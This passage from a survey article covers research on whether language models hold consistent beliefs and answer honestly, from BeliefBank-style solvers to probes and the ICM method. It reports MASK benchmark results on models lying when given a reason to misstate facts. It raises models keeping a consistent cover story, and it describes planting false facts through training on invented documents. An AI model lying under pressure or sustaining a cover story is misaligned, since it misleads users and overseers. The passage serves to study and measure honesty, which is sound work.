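Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.2 to "a daffodil is mortal", which gives a loss of 1.27. Raising the second probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, but lowering the first to 0.1 reduces it about as much. The model can therefore satisfy the rule by assigning a low probability to the true statement that a daffodil is a flower.

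A second version of the loss closes this loophole by using the known label of *A*. If *A* is true, the loss counts only the case where both statements are true, and becomes −ln(*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>). In the same example, it starts at 1.71. Accepting that daffodils are mortal lowers it to 0.21, while denying that they are flowers raises it to 3.91.

The researchers trained Macaw-large on facts about seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and tested it on BeliefBank's 85 animals and plants. They compared LoCo-LMs with ConCoRD and with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses labelled facts but no rules.

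| Method | Labelled facts used for training | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-large, unchanged | none | 81 | 83 |
| ConCoRD | none | 91 | 91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 796 that serve as conditions in rules | 3 | 72 |
| LoCo-LM | the same 796 | 96 | 99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 5% of all 1,072 | 72 | 82 |
| LoCo-LM | random 5% | 81 | 92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 10% | 91 | 90 |
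| LoCo-LM | random 10% | 89 | 93 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 75% | 97 | 98 |
| LoCo-LM | random 75% | 95 | 98 |

Most of the facts are false, so ordinary fine-tuning on the 796 conditions taught the model to call nearly everything false. Adding the rules prevented this. With a random sample of the facts instead, ordinary fine-tuning caught up quickly, and with 10 percent or more of the facts it had a slightly higher F1 than the LoCo-LM. The rules therefore helped most when labelled facts were scarce or covered only one side of the rules.

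LoCo-LM's best result beats ConCoRD's, but the comparison is uneven because ConCoRD used the labelled facts only to tune its settings and did not use the hand-made rules. LoCo-LM trained on both the facts and the rules, and its scores depend partly on those rules. Its speed advantage is clearer, as it answered the questions in 2,405 seconds, compared with 3,669 for ConCoRD.

Training on one kind of rule can also damage another kind of consistency. When the researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on implications, its F1 on BeliefBank rose from 27 to 98, but the share of cases where it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation fell from 34 to 1 percent. It almost always affirmed both or denied both statements in pairs such as "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Training on implications and negations together raised that share to 82 percent,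 with a lower F1 of 75.

The same implication-trained model satisfied 98 percent of the implications in EntailmentBank, compared with 59 to 87 percent for the original Llama 2, depending on how many steps of reasoning the test included. The score is weak evidence that the trained model had learned to reason, because every statement in the test is true and a model that affirms everything can't violate an implication. When asked to answer yes or no, the trained model answered yes 2,557 times out of 2,635 and never answered no; the other replies were invalid.

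Unlike BeliefBank, a model trained this way has no separate record of beliefs to inspect, and no solver checks its answers unless someone adds one. Researchers must also choose the rules in advance, and training on a false rule would teach the model to follow it.

### New uses for the memory

Other systems changed what the memory holds. BeliefBank stores the model's own answers, whereas TeachMe, described in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022), stores corrections from users. If TeachMe claims that a magnet can pick up a penny, a user can tell it that pennies are made of copper and that magnets don't attract copper. TeachMe can then retrieve those facts for a later question about a copper pan. After eight users each corrected its answers to five questions, its average score on 26 related questions rose from 38 to 55 percent. But in a separate test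 with simulated users, 27 of 50 failures involved a needed fact that was already in memory but that the search missed. TeachMe also has nothing like BeliefBank's solver to resolve conflicts between corrections.

Recent memories for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps or sessions, handle conflicts by storing probabilities. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, which keeps rival explanations side by side, such as "the service is down" and "the service is temporarily limiting requests". On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, its F1 fell from 42.4 to 22.6 when the researchers replaced this with a memory that stores single conclusions. That may overstate the benefit, since Mem0, an existing system that stores single conclusions, scored 35.2. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) found no clear benefit from probabilistic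 updating on part of the same test, where updating gave an F1 of 36.8 and keeping the newest value gave 36.3. Updating helped when the system could also estimate how reliable each statement was, for instance by giving less weight to "I think" than to "confirmed". On artificial examples with conflicting statements, it then scored 100 percent, against 67 for keeping the newest value, but it scored zero when the confident statements were the false ones.

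### Solver checks on newer models

Solvers can also find contradictions in the answers of newer models. In Salla and colleagues' method, the model translates each answer into logic before the solver checks it. When answers conflict, the solver identifies the ones responsible, which narrows down what the model has to revise. Across five open models, the share of question sets with no contradictions rose from 46–56 percent to 88–94 percent, and accuracy rose by four or five points. For one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question was slightly more accurate than the solver method (86 percent against 85), but left only 63 percent of the sets free of contradictions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 contradict themselves.

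## From consistent answers to a model's own beliefs and honesty

A BeliefBank entry can differ from the answer of the model that produced it. For example, after the solver's correction, the memory holds the system belief that a pine is not a vertebrate, but Macaw will still answer yes if asked directly whether a pine is a vertebrate. Macaw's raw answer is the evidence for the model's own belief.

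The correction makes the system more truthful because its answer to the user is now true. Honesty means saying what one believes, so whether the answer is honest depends on whether we count the memory or Macaw's raw answers as the beliefs. An answer read from the memory always matches it, so comparing the two can't reveal dishonesty. The corrected answer does, however, contradict the model belief expressed in Macaw's raw answer. In the entry about the rat, the solver introduced an error by making the system affirm that a rat is a cat, which Macaw had correctly denied. Someone who saw only the memory would wrongly blame Macaw for that mistake. A test of honesty therefore needs both the raw and the corrected answers.

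With feedback, the system puts "Swallows are not fish" before the question about gills. Macaw produces the new answer itself, but only after this hint, so whether the answer shows what Macaw believes depends on what counts as a belief.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour

By the practical standard Kassner and colleagues use, a system appears to believe that eagles are birds if it gives the same answer however the question is worded and gets the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. Their experiment tested implications but not rewordings.

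In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) defend a similar standard. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that one might as well call a raccoon's internal state a belief if treating it as one predicts what the raccoon will do. They add that a very strict definition would exclude many sincere human beliefs, since people are not fully consistent either. On this view, belief comes in degrees, and researchers can measure how belief-like a model's answers are.

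The models they tested had about 100 million parameters each. When a model correctly judged a statement such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it also correctly judged a consequence, such as "a viper has a brain", 85.6 percent of the time. A model that rejects "a viper has a brain" should logically also reject "a viper is a vertebrate", but the models made this reverse step only 16.5 percent of the time. A model could get the high score by learning the two facts separately, and the low score may partly reflect rules it never learned.

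Hase and colleagues found that, on a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5 percent of the time. This rose to 92 percent when the original answer was correct and fell to 61 percent when it was wrong, so many of the wrong answers look more like guesses than false beliefs. They also adjusted the models' parameters to reverse one answer at a time and recorded which other answers changed. They could find no reason why some beliefs were connected and others weren't.

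### Looking inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. A researcher can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting them pick one and paying them a dollar if it is true. A model can't receive the dollar and may have no preference for money. But researchers can read every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal marker that separates true sentences from false ones and that the model uses when it produces text. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to detect the marker in the larger model's internal states.

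They set four standards for such a marker, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on settled facts that the model ought to know. It should be coherent, meaning that it respects logic and stays the same when a statement is reworded. It should be uniform, so that one way of reading it works for statements about both cities and numbers. And the model should use it to guide its behavior.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were over 80 percent accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had found something that coincided with truth in the original data. Coherence isn't enough either, because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, can follow much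 the same logic as truth across a whole set of sentences.

The solver makes BeliefBank's labels coherent, and the 2021 experiment measured their accuracy. But Macaw uses these labels only when feedback copies a few into its prompt. REFLEX comes closer to what the model believes by checking whether it accepts its own reasons, though this evidence still comes from its answers.

### Honesty under pressure

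*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, scores truthfulness and honesty separately. It has over 1,500 test cases, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each case, one prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example while drafting a press statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure the benchmark uses, which include requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

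The researchers then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise, the model counts as having no belief on the matter. A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The researchers call a statement a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and they record an inaccuracy if the belief itself contradicts the facts. In a check of 150 cases, hand scoring matched the automatic result 86.4 percent of the time.

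Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would not detect the second trend.

The same comparison would flag both the pine and the rat in BeliefBank, since the system's answer differs from Macaw's neutral one. Neither is a lie by Ren and colleagues' definition, which requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, because the solver has no such intent. MASK assumes that the neutral answers are sincere, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would count as mistaken.

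### Internal Coherence Maximization

MASK leaves the model's answers as they are. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) is closer to BeliefBank in method, because it searches for a set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, New York University and other institutions introduced ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They wanted to use a model's own labels to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably.

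ICM gives every proposed set of labels a score:

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labelled examples})-(\text{number of inconsistencies})$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is an example, such as a question with a proposed answer, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is its label. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model predicts each label after seeing the other labeled examples. The factor α sets how much weight mutual predictability gets relative to inconsistencies.

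BeliefBank's solver penalizes changes to Macaw's answers, whereas ICM has no fixed answers. The model scores each label anew given the others, so its own judgment of which labels fit together replaces most of BeliefBank's 2,612 rules. The remaining rules are very general: two different answers to a question can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A.

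Each method has to block a trivial solution. In BeliefBank, this is a memory that marks every statement false, which the backward rules discourage. In ICM, it is giving every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. The logical rules are meant to prevent this. When Wen and colleagues removed them, the labels almost always collapsed to a single value in a task about comparing responses, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. As worded, the TruthfulQA rule would not exclude labelling everything false, so something else must usually prevent it there.

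Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. The model picks the more likely label for an example, and the program fixes any inconsistency this creates. The program keeps a change that raises the score. It sometimes also keeps one that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it recover from a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

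They tested ICM on Llama 3 models that had not been trained as assistants. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is for an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses only simple logical consistency to look for a pattern in a model's internal states.

| Task | ICM | Training on reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
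| GSM8K: is the mathematical solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | not reported |

Each reference label for Alpaca came from one human judgement, which may be why ICM did better there. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60 percent of the time, so ICM recovered an ability that training on their labels could not have produced. CCS did much worse on all three tasks where the researchers tried it, which fits Herrmann and Levinstein's view that logical coherence alone is too weak.

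The results also complicate the idea that raw answers show what a model believes. Asked directly, the same Llama models were right about 60 percent of the time on TruthfulQA and 48 percent on GSM8K. Those scores alone would suggest that the models had few real beliefs, but the information could be recovered. In another test, Wen and colleagues made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and these worked less well as examples for the model. They suspect that ICM's errors follow the model's own understanding of the task.

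In a larger trial, the team used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on those labels and used it to train an assistant. Another Anthropic reward model then evaluated the assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But the ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels.

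ICM failed when the researchers decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model's labels were no more accurate than guesses. ICM finds a concept that the model already associates with the task, which may not be the one the researchers want. If a model associates "true" with what most readers would accept, its labels could agree with one another and still not show which claims the model has reason to think are false.

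### When coherence tracks truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log probability, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it:

$$\text{coherence}=\log_2P(a_1)+\log_2P(a_2\mid a_1)+\log_2P(a_3\mid a_1,a_2)+\dots$$

ICM's score is a close variant that conditions each label on all the others. Reversing the sign of coherence gives a description length, the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities, so the most coherent answers are the ones that compress best.

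Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a model gives probability 0.8 to "a swallow is not a fish" and, given that answer, 0.95 to "a swallow has no gills". The two answers together have probability 0.76, or a surprisal of 0.4 bits. Calling the swallow a fish with gills is just as consistent, but if the model gives 0.2 to "fish" and then 0.95 to "gills", that pair has a surprisal of 2.4 bits. The mixed answer, not a fish but with gills, has a surprisal of 4.6 bits. Coherence leads to the true pair here only because the model favored the right answer at the start. If it had given 0.8 to "fish", the false pair would have had the lowest surprisal, at 0.4 bits.

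The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues generalizes this dependence to learning from some labelled examples and many unlabelled questions, with a penalty for answers that are hard to compress. The best worst-case guarantee of accuracy comes from the starting probabilities closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process for language tasks. Coherent answers should therefore tend to be true where the training text has taught the model roughly the right expectations, but coherence can reinforce an error where the text is systematically wrong. Part of the argument for the case with no labels rests on a conjecture, and the team did not directly compare their penalty with alternatives.

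The theory doesn't cover sincerity. Someone who sticks to a consistent cover story also gives answers that predict one another, and a model could do the same when playing a character or tailoring its answers to the audience it expects.

### How deep a belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, a more recent test of models' beliefs, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To plant each fact, they used a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the model's parameters, or further training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then checked whether the model applied the fact in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it held on to the fact through four rounds of debate with another model.

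With prompting, the model used the false fact in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. BeliefBank's feedback also works through the prompt, so it may change a model's answer without changing its belief. Training on documents had a deeper effect, and the model kept most of those beliefs through the debate. The exceptions were false facts that clash with basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

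Probes of the model's internal activations also gave mixed results. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the prompted facts as true, although the model gave them up under pressure. Slocum and colleagues then used a smaller Llama model to train a stricter probe to tell planted falsehoods from true statements. It identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones planted by document training: all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may be detecting traces of the artificial documents.

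Even an answer that a model gives every time can be fragile. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. They propose a measure called neighbour-consistency belief, which also includes the model's answers to about eight related questions for each main one. The score is the model's accuracy on the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the related ones. A model that always answers the main question correctly, but answers two related ones correctly 90 and 40 percent of the time, scores 0.6.

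The team then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring 35 percent of such perfectly repeated answers in four models. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percent in the high-scoring group and by 23 to 29 percent in the low-scoring group. So knowing the surrounding facts reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't prevent it. Because the score counts only correct answers, it can't detect a firmly held false belief.

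A measure from September 2026 can. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use probes to sort statements into those a model believes, disbelieves or leaves open. The stability of a belief *P* is

$$\gamma(P)=\text{share of the other statements }x\text{ not disbelieved for which }\Pr(P\mid x)>t$$

where *t* is the lowest probability that the probe gives to anything the model believes. To estimate the conditional probability, they probe the model's internal state on a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*". A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the belief about Oslo less stable.

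Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. To test whether stability predicted behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability and challenged the model three times about each. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lay wholly above zero in only 11. The measure of movement also treats rises and falls in confidence alike. Dies and colleagues advise against training models to maximize stability, since a false belief that no counterevidence could change would score very high.
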